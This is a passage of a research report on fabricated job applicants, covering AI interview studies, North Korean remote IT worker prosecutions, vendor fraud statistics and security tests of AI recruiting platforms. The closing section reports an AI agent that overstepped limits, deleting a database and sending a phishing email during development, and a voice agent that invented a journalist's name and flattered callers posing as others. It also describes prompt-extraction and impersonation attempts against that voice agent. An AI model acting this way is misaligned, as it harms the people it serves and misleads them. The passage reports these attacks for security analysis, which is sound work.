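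The evidence on ordinary exaggeration is better. Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues tested it in eight interview studies, reported in *From Opacity to Transparency*. Applicants who knew that an AI would evaluate them presented themselves more deceptively than those who expected a human evaluator. The AI's scores did not distinguish honest applicants from deceptive ones. Human evaluators who saw those scores relied on them and discounted their own judgment.

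University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, an account of the same research, adds that human evaluators generally gave lower ratings to applicants who embellished. Together, the findings suggest that an AI score can make a human reviewer worse at noticing exaggeration. This limits what employers can conclude from Jabarian and Henkel's trial, in which the voice agent only conducted the interview. If an employer adds an AI score, a human reviewer may offer less protection than in the trial.

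Telling applicants what the AI would look for brought their exaggeration back to about the level seen with human evaluators. This is useful for employers, who often keep their criteria secret for fear that applicants will exploit them. The finding may not apply to people who set out to deceive, since they could use the same information to prepare.

*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that a model using facial expressions and head movements detected lying in interviews much better than 30 human interviewers did. The test used only 30 videos, all new to the model and all of applicants to a single company, which is too few to justify rejecting anyone. The model was also trained to detect deception, unlike the ordinary scoring system that Lakhiwal and colleagues tested.

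### Whether interviews solve the résumé problem

The argument for replacing résumé screening with AI interviews is that interviews give employers better information. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different kinds of interview or to no interview. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the completed interviews. The AI's scores predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores or résumé measures.

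That result is impressive, but the study used LinkedIn to measure whether people had a job and how senior it was, so it doesn't show that high scorers did better work. Someone who is good at impressing one AI interviewer may also impress the next employer's, particularly since most of the largest American companies used this tool. The applications also date from 2024, when AI models were much weaker at supplying answers.

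*Beyond the Resumé* (2026) proposes an interview system that updates its estimate of an applicant's ability after each answer. The researchers tested it on applicants simulated by a language model. They use the term "applicant-hacking" for simulated applicants accidentally revealing their assigned ability level, so their safeguards against it are not evidence that the system can resist deception by real applicants.

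Critics reply that interviews only shift the deception from the résumé to the interview. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) argues that a correct answer in a remote interview may no longer show who did the reasoning, but it rejects the conclusion that such interviews are useless. It recommends follow-up questions about the candidate's own decisions, because these are harder to prepare for than a standard list. For jobs that involve AI, it suggests letting candidates use AI and assessing how they check and correct its output.

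This middle position fits the evidence best. Text hidden in a résumé doesn't help with a question about how the applicant handled a difficult customer, provided that the interview score doesn't depend on the résumé. An applicant who invented five years of experience has to keep up the story, but live AI help makes that easier. Features such as a fixed guide and the same topics for everyone make AI interviews consistent, but also easier to prepare for. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles.

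Interviews also drive away honest applicants. Avery and colleagues found that having applicants record answers alone cut the share who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for live online interviews, and some of the most qualified applicants dropped out. In *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of invited applicants completed a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. Applicants who have an AI produce their answers spend little effort on each interview and have less reason to give up, so deceivers could make up a higher share of those who remain than of the original pool.

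## Court cases and government warnings about fabricated remote workers

The best-documented fabricated applicants are North Korean. Since about 2014, North Korea's government has employed skilled IT workers who pose as citizens of other countries, take remote jobs and hand over most of their pay to the government. US courts have sentenced several people who helped them. The court records show how workers and helpers kept up a false identity after a job offer, but contain much less about the early steps of hiring, where employers use AI.

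The money pays for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States and allied governments published in July. A UN Security Council resolution requires member states to send home North Koreans who earn income on their territory, with few exceptions, so the workers can rarely take such jobs under their own names. Many live in North Korea, China or Russia.

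The scheme grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many employers began to hire people they had never met. The main American prosecutions cover conduct that began between 2019 and 2022. The US government published a detailed warning in May 2022 and has updated it several times since.

### How much money the scheme makes

Official estimates put the scheme's revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to the May 2022 warning, one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. UN estimates put the total at $250 million to $600 million a year, according to My Privacy Blog. The US Treasury's figure for 2024 is nearly $800 million, according to Hyde (2026) in *FBI*. Because the UN and Treasury figures come from different bodies, the difference between them doesn't show that the scheme grew by that much. North Korea's government keeps 85% to 90% of the revenue, according to an estimate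 in the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

The five court cases in the table below add up to about $26 million over several years, or 3% of the Treasury's figure for 2024 alone. The gap could mean that most of the workers escaped prosecution or worked for employers outside the United States, or that the Treasury's estimate is too high.

A rough check suggests the estimate of $800 million is at least possible. In the two largest cases, the scheme made $50,000 to $60,000 per deceived employer. At $50,000 each, $800 million would take about 16,000 jobs a year. The FBI puts the number of workers in the thousands, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing for employers, reports that these workers often hold several full-time jobs at once.

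### What defendants have admitted and what prosecutors allege

Most of the people who appear in American courts in these cases are helpers who live in the United States. Many ran a "laptop farm", a home where they kept employers' laptops switched on and connected so that someone abroad could control them.

| Case | Status | Employers deceived | Revenue | Paid to the helpers | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
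| Christina Chapman, Arizona | Guilty plea | More than 300 | More than $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | Guilty pleas | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, among six people | 108 and 92 months |
| Erick Prince, New York | Sentenced | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot, Tennessee | Sentenced | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |
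| Ohio indictment of October 2026 | Alleged | More than 70 | About $3 million | – | No verdict yet |

Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication), aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Arizona Woman Sentenced For Information Technology Worker Fraud Scheme For North Korea*. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) gives her sentence and the scale of the fraud. Fortune (2025) reports that Chapman accepted laptops at her home, installed remote-access software and filled in identity forms for the workers. She also kept notes on the employer and false identity linked to each laptop.

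In the Wangs' case, described in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026), Kejia Wang supervised at least five other helpers, who together kept hundreds of laptops in their homes. He travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. The conspirators used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans. Both men admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also admitted conspiracy to commit identity theft.

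One employer in that case was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone abroad used the contractor's laptop to access technical files covered by US arms-export controls and stole some of them. The Wangs pleaded guilty, but the case against eight other defendants, who remain at large, is unresolved.

The same caution applies to Prince, because the figures of 64 employers and $943,000 cover a scheme for which prosecutors indicted five people. Court documents link Prince himself to at least three workers. By May 2026, one of the other four defendants was awaiting trial, one was awaiting extradition and two were fugitives, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026).

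In both Prince's and Knoot's cases, the employers spent more on checking and repairing their systems than on wages. Knoot's victims paid the workers more than $250,000, then spent over $500,000 on checks and repairs. Prince's victims spent more than $1 million on checks and repairs. Knoot received $15,100 for his part.

The charges in the Ohio indictment have not been proven. The Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people: two Americans, whom police arrested; ten people based in China; and two whose names are under seal. It also announced that the FBI had taken action at more than 40 homes in Texas in September and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that the department did not answer when asked whether the arrests and the Texas searches were connected.

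A Virginia man who held a top secret clearance pleaded guilty to helping North Korean remote workers and will be sentenced in January, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). In August, Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that a federal agency had hired one of these workers.

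### Which hiring steps failed

In every case, an employer accepted an application made under an invented identity or another person's. The applicants lied about who they were and where they lived, but often not about what they could do. The July 2026 alert describes many of the workers as highly skilled, and they usually did the work. Even a résumé screener or interview bot that measured ability perfectly would therefore have recommended them.

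The FBI reported in October 2026 that North Koreans increasingly win a job and then pay freelancers, usually in South Asia or West Africa, a fraction of the salary to do the work. They also pay freelancers to send out applications and attend interviews. So the person on the résumé, the person in the interview and the person doing the work may be three different people.

Identity checks failed mainly because the identities were real. A background check on a stolen identity returns the record of the American it belongs to, who may have a clean history and be authorized to work. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received 60 months in prison after selling stolen identities to workers who used them at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

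Some employers had relied on other companies to vet workers. Prince's company supplied "certified" IT workers, although he knew that they were abroad and using false identities. The Wangs set up companies with no staff or business so that the workers would seem to come from real American firms. An employer that hires through a contractor may never see the evidence the contractor relied on.

Much less is known about how the workers got through interviews. The Justice Department's accounts of the Wang, Prince and Knoot cases don't describe any interviews. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reported that workers had altered their faces in video interviews. Six months later, the FBI (2025) added that American helpers had attended interviews in the workers' place. The FBI gave no count of either, so nobody can tell from the public record whether deepfakes or stand-ins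 are the larger problem. This matters to employers choosing a defence, because deepfake detectors don't catch stand-ins.

The cases document the delivery of equipment better than any other step. The victim companies in the Knoot case sent laptops to homes in Nashville, addressed to "Andrew M.", a real person who did not live there and whose identity the conspirators had stolen. The companies' systems then showed someone working from Nashville while the worker was in China.

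Storing laptops features prominently in the cases partly because the helpers who do it are easier to catch. They live within reach of American police and have the evidence in their homes, while the people who write the applications and sit the interviews are mostly abroad. The cases therefore can't show which step is weakest.

### What the records say about AI

The Justice Department's 2026 announcements about the Wangs, Prince and Knoot, and the Ohio indictment don't mention software that screened an application. Such software may still have been involved. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants deceived employers, regardless of whether a recruiter or a program read the résumé first. The Wangs' victims included many Fortune 500 companies, which are more likely than small firms to use automated screening. But many of the applications date from 2020 to 2023, before screeners built on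 large language models were common.

The cases are therefore good evidence that employers hire fabricated applicants, but they provide almost no evidence on whether AI screening affects how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need to compare employers that use AI screening with those that don't, or track applications known to be false through a screening system.

Governments say more about the workers' own use of AI. According to the July 2026 alert, workers may use language models to write convincing profiles and messages in languages they speak poorly. The FBI said in its July 2025 notice that Americans have helped the workers buy access to AI models. In *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an Amazon security executive made a similar point about false work histories. But the scheme doesn't depend on AI. The freelancers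 the FBI described in October 2026 fill in as many applications as they can by hand in a set time.

### Official advice and its weaknesses

In January 2025, the FBI advised employers to look for typing errors in résumés, compare applications for repeated text or contact details, and complete as much of hiring and onboarding as possible in person. In July 2025 it added more specific checks. The table lists some of them, along with later warnings from the FBI and its allies and the honest applicants who are likely to find each check hardest.

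| Check | Weakness | Honest applicants most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Look for errors and odd wording | Language models write fluent text | People writing in a second language |
| Meet in person, with fingerprints or a drug test | A paid helper may attend | People who live far away or can't easily travel |
| Require live video with a clear background | A helper may appear on camera | People with poor connections or shared homes |
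| Send equipment only to the address on the identity document | Workers forge documents | People who have recently moved |
| Require a US passport | Workers forge documents | Lawful workers who aren't citizens, and citizens without passports |

Paid stand-ins have done the most to weaken government advice on verifying applicants. In July 2025, the FBI recommended in-person fingerprinting or drug testing to confirm an applicant's identity and location. By October 2026, it was warning that fraudulent remote workers pay Americans to give fingerprints and urine samples in their place. A fingerprint proves identity only if the employer compares it with one that belongs to the real person, or later checks that whoever gave it is doing the job.

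In July 2025, the FBI also suggested that interviewers ask candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, since this may disrupt an AI-generated picture. The experiment by Firc and colleagues supports the general idea, as fakes became easier to detect when people performed actions. The hand test does not protect against a helper who appears as themselves. Keeping pictures from the interview and comparing them with later meetings, as the FBI also advises, does protect against this unless the same helper attends those meetings too.

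The October 2026 notice therefore recommends "identity in depth", which means combining many weak signs and continuing to check after the person has started work. These signs include remote-control software on a work laptop, and bank details or addresses that change unusually often. The FBI warns that no sign is reliable on its own, because each also occurs among honest remote workers.

A simple example shows both why combining signs helps and where it can go wrong. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 applicants are fabricated, and that a warning sign appears in half of them and in 5% of honest applicants. The employer would flag 50 fabricated applicants and 4,995 honest ones, so only 1% of the flags would be correct. If the employer instead requires three independent signs, each with the same rates, the numbers are:

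fabricated: 100 × 0.5³ = 12.5

honest: 99,900 × 0.05³ ≈ 12.5

Half the flags are now correct, though the employer misses seven out of eight fabricated applicants.

But the signs are probably not independent. An honest immigrant may write unusual English, have a foreign degree that is slow to verify and have recently changed address, so adding more signs like these would mostly identify immigrants. If each further sign appears in half of the honest applicants who already have one, the employer would flag about 1,250 honest people. Even if the signs always occurred together in fabricated applicants, and the employer caught 50 of them, only 4% of the flags would be correct.

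### Honest applicants and discrimination law

In an October 2026 notice, the FBI warned that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks of generating false positives" that could harm real employees and exclude qualified applicants. It also advised against relying on lists of banned names. The names on these lists often belong to victims of identity theft, who could lose job offers as a result.

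American law limits how employers can screen for fabricated applicants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring decisions based on national origin or race, as Welling and colleagues explain, and the Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits discrimination by citizenship status. An employer that ran extra checks only on applicants with Asian names or foreign accents could break the law even if its concern about fraud were genuine. Welling and colleagues advise employers to apply the same checks to everyone who seeks a similar job and to record objective reasons for each decision, such as identity documents that don't match.

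The FBI lists requiring a US passport among the measures that make the fraud harder. But when American employers complete Form I-9, which records that a new hire may work in the country, the law forbids them to demand a particular document or more documents than the form requires, and Welling and colleagues warn against doing so. An employer might check identity separately, at another stage, but a passport requirement would still exclude every lawful worker who isn't a citizen. An employer that wants stronger proof would be safer accepting several kinds of document and checking each more carefully.

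Neither the FBI's two 2025 notices nor the July 2026 alert discusses disabled applicants. Someone who sought remote work because of a disability may be unable to travel to an office, and a camera test may be unsuitable for people who are blind or can't make the requested movement. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for applicants, so a company with a compulsory in-person or video check needs an alternative. The applicant could, for example, visit a notary or another trusted person near home, though a paid helper could exploit that as well.

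The burden of checks also depends on when the employer makes them. Asking every applicant to travel would burden thousands of people who will never receive an offer. Far fewer people are affected if the employer verifies identity only after choosing a finalist, but before granting access to its systems. The FBI's July 2025 notice supports part of this approach by advising employers to withhold all access until the background check is complete.

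### The sanctions risk of paying such a worker

A deceived employer may also have broken the law. Security Magazine explains that US sanctions broadly prohibit transferring money or property to anyone acting for North Korea's government. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces them under strict liability, so it can penalise a company that did not know whom it was paying. The July 2026 alert warns that paying the workers may be illegal in other countries, including Japan and South Korea.

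Checking an employee's name against a sanctions list does little to reduce this risk, because the name on the payroll belongs to a real American or a newly created American company. The people on the list usually handle the money later. In October 2026, for example, the Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of each laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean companies (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). An employer is more likely to notice that the name on a bank account doesn't match the employee's, or that the employee asks to be paid in cryptocurrency.

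It is uncertain how often OFAC would punish an honest mistake. In its announcements about the Wangs, Prince and Knoot, the Justice Department treats the employers as victims and reports no penalty against any of them, but this doesn't guarantee that OFAC will always be lenient.

The risk rises once an employer suspects that a worker's identity is fabricated. State law may require the employer to pay a dismissed worker's final wages promptly, while sanctions law may forbid the payment. Welling and colleagues suggest that the employer get legal advice before paying anything more and, if necessary, hold the money in a blocked or escrow account. They add that some workers disguise extortion demands as requests for severance pay. According to the FBI's January 2025 notice, workers have held stolen data and code for ransom after employers discovered their deception, and in some cases have published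 the code.

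## Reports and surveys from employers and security companies

Employers and security companies have published much more than the courts have about how fabricated applicants get through screening and interviews. But most of these companies sell protection against the fraud, and outsiders usually can't check their data.

### How KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker

*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) is the fullest account from an employer, written by the chief executive of KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks. In 2024, a North Korean used a stolen American identity to get hired as a software engineer on the company's internal AI team.

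The applicant passed all of KnowBe4's checks. HR staff interviewed him by video four times and confirmed he matched the photograph on his application. The background check came back clear because he used a real person's identity. His references also passed, although the company contacted them only by email.

The man had supplied the photograph himself, a stock picture that someone had altered with AI. So comparing it with his face on the calls showed that he resembled the picture, but not that he was the American whose name he was using.

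KnowBe4 discovered the problem only after it had sent a new employee a computer. On the evening of 15 July 2024, security software detected malware on it. When the security team contacted the employee, he said he was fixing a slow router. He then declined a call and stopped replying. The team isolated the computer about 25 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4 reports that it lost no data, partly because new employees start with restricted access.

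If he had done his job, the company might have employed him for much longer. IT Brief New Zealand reports that one organisation hired three North Koreans who were "model employees" and noticed them only when it issued a third laptop to the same address. Published cases therefore probably over-represent workers who attack their employer or make a careless mistake.

### What KnowBe4 changed

Three months later, *North Korean IT Worker Threat* (Sjouwerman, 2024) listed ten changes to KnowBe4's hiring. Recruiters now speak to references by phone and ask suspicious candidates casual questions, such as where they like to eat in their home town. The company was also moving to an identity-checking company that compares the applicant's face with the identity document. KnowBe4 sends equipment only to the address on the application or to a shop that checks the recipient's identity.

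KnowBe4 believes the delivery rule would have prevented the incident, since anyone at a house can sign for an ordinary parcel. But it acknowledges in the same article that some people had already found ways around collecting equipment in person. The company also decided against interviewing everyone in person because it hires remotely and the process would not scale.

KnowBe4's recruiters now check how an applicant's email address is structured and whether the phone number is an internet number instead of an ordinary mobile one. These two checks soon identified other suspicious applicants. KnowBe4 does not report how many honest applicants share these features, so the checks' false rejection rate is unknown. If an applicant seems slightly suspicious, recruiters also search property and court records. Welling and colleagues list data privacy among the obligations that employers must balance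 against such checks.

### AI help before and after the job offer

KnowBe4 found no sign that its hire had used AI in his résumé or interviews. He knew the résumé well and had probably done the work it described. This is weak evidence that he had no AI help, because interviewers can't see a candidate's screen.

Reports on other workers describe much heavier use of AI. In June 2025, someone applied for a remote job as an AI architect at Nisos, a company that investigates fraudulent applicants and employees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, his résumé repeated the job advertisement almost word for word and listed tools that did not exist when he claimed to have used them. Nisos worked with law enforcement and stayed in contact with him for several months without revealing its suspicions.

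Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*, published in June 2026, describes a group of 22 operatives with their own managers and team leads, and attributes it to North Korea with "high confidence". The operatives confirmed each other's employment and acted as each other's references, so phoning a reference might not have exposed them.

Operatives used two interview methods that a deepfake detector would not catch. In some interviews, they displayed ChatGPT's answers on screen over the video call, so they could read them while looking at the interviewer. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes others in which an American helper appeared on camera while an operative supplied the technical answers.

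The most direct evidence of AI use comes from recordings that some workers made of their own calls. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, an August 2026 report by Recorded Future, another security company, describes workers pasting the interviewer's transcribed questions into ChatGPT and reading out the answers, often word for word even when they were wrong. The workers also set up a separate ChatGPT assistant for each false identity to keep its life story consistent, which could help them answer KnowBe4's questions about a candidate's home town.

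Recorded Future attributes the word-for-word answers to poor English, a lack of expertise, or both. But in another recording, a manager praises a worker's coding while complaining about his absences. The worker may have been competent, or may have had help from AI or colleagues.

Companies that develop AI models can also observe this activity. Anthropic (2025) announced in August that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to obtain and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case study of this fraud. A developer can examine what people ask its model but has no access to employers' hiring records, so it can't readily tell how many of these people would have got the job without AI.

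The security company CrowdStrike, quoted by CoinGeek, also found that the workers rely on AI coding assistants and translation tools after they are hired. An employer that allows such tools may see nothing unusual in this.

### How many applications lead to an offer

Nisos's group sent a very large number of applications between December 2024 and September 2025. TechRadar gives the number of interviews, so readers can calculate the success rate at each step.

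| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | – |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 13% |
| Offers | 76 | 0.35% |

The 0.35% is the share of interviews that led to an offer, although Nisos describes it as the share of applications. About one in 2,200 applications, or 0.05%, led to an offer.

The group's 13% interview rate is high compared with Greenhouse's figures, which imply that only about 3% of applications lead to a conversation. If the figures are comparable, the group's applications were more than four times as likely as ordinary ones to lead to an interview. The group used software to tailor its résumés to each job, which could explain the difference.

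The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different jobs and may define an interview differently. It also doesn't show whether AI or people screened the applications. But it suggests that early screening did little to stop these applicants and may have favoured them.

The operatives received only one offer for every 285 interviews. The number of interviews is hard to believe, at about 980 per operative, or between three and four a day for nine months, including weekends. Many were probably short first calls or automated interviews. If the figures come from the dashboard the group used to track its performance, operatives may also have exaggerated their activity to please their managers. Inventing offers would have been harder, because a manager would expect wages to follow.

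Judging by these figures, AI help did not make the operatives convincing candidates. It may have made it easier for them to keep trying, and the 22 people still received 76 offers, an average of about three and a half each.

Success rates per identity differ greatly from success rates per application. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* that Material Security, which monitors companies' email and files, found 2,429 suspected North Korean personas in its customers' hiring over one year. Of these, 1,100 (45%) reached an interview or a later step, and 27 (1.1%) reached onboarding. A persona can apply to many companies and needs only one interview to count among the 1,100, so the rate per persona is higher than the rate per application.

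Material Security's count of 27 includes personas that had received an offer letter or begun a background check, so some may never have started work. The company saw 41% of all the personas at more than one organisation, and one at 19. Adding up employers' reports would therefore count many personas more than once.

The identity-management company Okta linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews at 5,000 organisations, according to *North Korean IT workers target healthcare jobs* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is about 50 interviews per identity. Nisos's single group reported more than three times as many interviews in total. Either Okta saw only a small part of the scheme, or the two companies count interviews differently.

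### Workers found in healthcare, sales and marketing

Some of these workers have found jobs outside IT. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, an August 2026 report by Huntress, which monitors its customers' computers for attacks, describes five people the company considers likely North Korean workers. They held jobs in IT, sales and marketing, and the medical profession. All five had already been hired, so the report can't show how many people are applying for such jobs.

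Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025) had already listed healthcare and finance among the affected industries. But the healthcare job applications Okta found included some for software work, such as developing mobile apps and electronic record systems. Applying for medical and marketing jobs would be a larger change, although five people are too few to establish a trend.

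Three of the five worked for an Australian healthcare organisation and claimed to be Chinese. Huntress compared the identity documents of two of them. Someone had photographed their passports eight minutes apart with the same model of phone, and their electricity bills contained the same odd spelling mistakes. These similarities strongly suggest that one person prepared both sets of documents.

The evidence that the workers were North Korean is weaker. Their accounts were busiest at 9 a.m. North Korean time, but Huntress notes that this is also within working hours in Australia and China. The workers hid their locations with a service that North Korean workers are known to use, though other people use it too. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) omits Huntress's "likely" and presents the three as North Koreans.

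The other two worked in financial services. One was discovered when another security company warned the employer. Huntress found the second by searching its customers' computers for the same kinds of remote-control and video equipment. He had started work 13 days earlier. His identity documents combined a real person's valid details with an altered photograph, so a check of the document numbers alone would have cleared him.

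### Stolen data and blackmail

The damage a fabricated employee can do depends largely on what a new account can open. Material Security examined four companies where a suspected fabricated applicant had recently reached onboarding. At one, about 400,000 files contained Social Security numbers, and 68% of them were open to every employee or to anyone with a link. Another company shared files containing bank details with almost no one except the files' owners. As Zorz points out, a fabricated employee at the first company could have collected a great deal of personal data without breaking into anything.

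New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre disclosed a blackmail case in its 2026 threat report, according to *Face-to-face interviews urged amid threat of North Korean posers* (Tilo, 2026). A large business had hired a remote IT contractor who used forged documents and a local address. He had recruited a New Zealand citizen to receive and operate the company's laptop. The business grew suspicious and contacted the authorities, who identified him as North Korean. When the business dismissed him and refused to pay for his work, he claimed to have commercially sensitive information and threatened to release it.

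News reports from September and October 2026 describe the same incident, and they do not establish whether the worker had the data or released it. Other companies have faced similar threats. Sophos, a security company, calls extortion a secondary source of income for these workers and warns that the risk is greatest after a dismissal. In October 2026, the FBI said some workers had threatened physical violence to demand payment.

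An employer that discovers such a worker should therefore block his access before telling him he is fired. The New Zealand centre also recommends interviewing applicants face to face and having new staff collect their equipment in person. Requiring in-person collection might have failed here, because the worker had a local helper who could have collected the laptop.

### The claim that half of remote IT applications are suspect

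The highest estimate of fabricated applications comes from Endorsed, a start-up that uses AI to check applicants' identities. It found patterns associated with North Korean fraud in 11% of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States in the third quarter of 2024 and in 44% a year later. Its estimate for the most recent quarter was 47% (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*).

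The 47% applies only to remote IT jobs, where Endorsed considers the fraud most concentrated. The company also describes a sample of 175,000 applications from 2026, but that sample covers all kinds of jobs and includes only applications it had already flagged, so the 47% can't have been calculated from it. Gerut does not say how many applications the 47% is based on.

Endorsed counts applications with suspicious patterns, without confirming who sent them. Some may come from other fraudsters or from honest people. However, the rise since 2024 limits how many can be false alarms. If Endorsed's detector was better than chance, it can't have wrongly flagged more than 11% of honest applications in 2024, since it flagged only 11% of all applications. If the detector and the behaviour of honest applicants have not changed since then, the share of fabricated applications in the latest quarter must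 be at least:

(0.47 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 40%

Either assumption could be wrong. Endorsed may have added new patterns to its detector. Honest applicants also increasingly use AI to tailor their résumés to job advertisements, and a close match with the advertisement was one of the signs that made Nisos suspicious. Companies that buy fraud detection may also receive more fraudulent applications than other companies.

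Even if the 47% is right, far fewer than half of the people applying may be fabricated, because one operative can send many applications. Nisos's 22 operatives each sent about 28 a day for about nine months, nearly as many in total as Endorsed's whole flagged sample. If an honest job seeker sends one a day, then of every 100 applications, 47 would come from fewer than two operatives and 53 from 53 honest people, so only about 3% of the people applying would be operatives. Recorded Future found some workers sending at least 60 applications a day, sometimes several for the same job under different names.

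More than a quarter of the flagged applications listed a Texas address, the University of North Texas was among the universities listed most often, and Sai, Michael, David and Kevin were common first names. Sai is a common Indian name, and an honest Indian graduate of a Texas university could easily share several of these traits. Endorsed's chief executive, David Head, told Gerut that these traits alone, even several together, should never make an applicant suspicious.

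CrowdStrike found that infiltrations by North Korean IT workers had more than tripled in a year, according to *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (Gerut, 2025). Part of that increase could reflect better detection, since a security company finds more cases as it learns what to look for. Recorded Future forecasts that the activity will "very likely" continue to expand, but does not estimate what share of applicants it will account for.

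### How the share of fabricated applicants affects a detector

As with hidden text and altered faces, a detector's flags are less reliable when fabricated applicants are rare. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 applicants are fabricated, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants. It would flag 18 of the 20 fabricated applicants and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, would be correct.

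The table shows how the same detector would perform with other shares of fabricated applicants.

| Fabricated applicants | Correct flags per 1,000 applicants | Wrong flags per 1,000 applicants | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 47% | 423 | 27 | 94% |

If Endorsed's estimate is right, an employer filling remote IT jobs could trust most of this detector's flags. For a job that attracts few fabricated applicants, such as one that requires daily attendance at an office, nearly all the flags would be wrong. An employer therefore can't rely on an accuracy figure from one kind of job when it hires for another, and can't judge how many flags to trust from a vendor's advertised 90% alone.

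If 2% of applicants are fabricated, rejecting everyone the detector flags would exclude almost three honest applicants for each fabricated one. Checking the 67 flagged people a second time would be much fairer. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag about 16 fabricated applicants and two or three honest ones, so 87% of its flags would be correct. To keep the mistakes unrelated, the second check has to use different evidence from the first.

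## Published security tests of recruiting platforms and HR agents

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers reported logging in as administrators on two commercial recruiting platforms. Careful checks on applicants achieve little if an outsider has that access. The researchers also tried to manipulate both platforms' chatbots but got almost nothing from them. In a student project, by contrast, text in a job application controlled nearly every step of a model hiring system.

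### CodeWall's test of Jack & Jill

Jack & Jill, a London start-up, runs two voice agents. Jack advises job seekers and matches them with jobs, while Jill helps employers recruit. About 49,000 candidates had spoken with Jack by October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, set an AI agent on the platform in late February 2026. In *Jack & Jill went up the hill* (2026), a CIO.com article, CodeWall's chief executive, Paul Price, says the agent had no specific instructions beyond "hack this target". CodeWall's *AI vs AI* describes four flaws that the agent found:

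- a tool for fetching web pages that could also reach the platform's internal services
- a test mode, left on in the live product, that let people create accounts without proving they owned the email address
- a missing check on whether someone receiving administrator rights had logged in as an employer or as a job seeker
- a rule that assigned users to a company by their email domain without confirming that they worked there

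Each flaw gave little access by itself, but together they let the agent create an account, join an existing company and become its administrator. The agent could then read the company's contract with Jack & Jill, see its team members' details and change its job advertisements. All four flaws are faults in access control (the rules on who may see or change what), and none involves a language model.

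The agent also spoke to Jack using synthetic speech. Their 28 rounds of conversation began with ordinary questions from a candidate and ended with attempts to extract Jack's instructions. Jack refused to reveal them but went along with false identities. When the agent posed as a TechCrunch journalist, Jack invented a name for the journalist and claimed to have read all his work. When the agent posed as Donald Trump and said he had bought the company, Jack called him "Mr. President" but referred his demand for data to the company's staff.

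The agent gained nothing by using false identities, since the main fact Jack confirmed was a funding figure that the "journalist" had already mentioned. But accepting a caller's claimed identity is a risk when something depends on who the caller is. For example, an interview bot that did so would let a stand-in take a candidate's interview.

Twenty-eight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%, since 0.9^28 ≈ 0.05. The true limit is higher because the early rounds were harmless questions. A dishonest applicant would want to change how Jack assessed or matched a candidate, but CodeWall describes no attempt to do this.

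### How much of CodeWall's account others have confirmed

Price told Sowash in *Hacking Jack & Jill*, a podcast interview, that CodeWall had tested Jack & Jill without asking permission, as part of CodeWall's marketing. He argued that many companies invite ethical hackers to report flaws, but did not say that Jack & Jill was one of them. Testing a live platform without permission puts real applicants' data at risk, especially when an agent chooses its own methods. Price told CIO.com that during development the agent once deleted an entire database and once sent a phishing email. CodeWall has since added safeguards.

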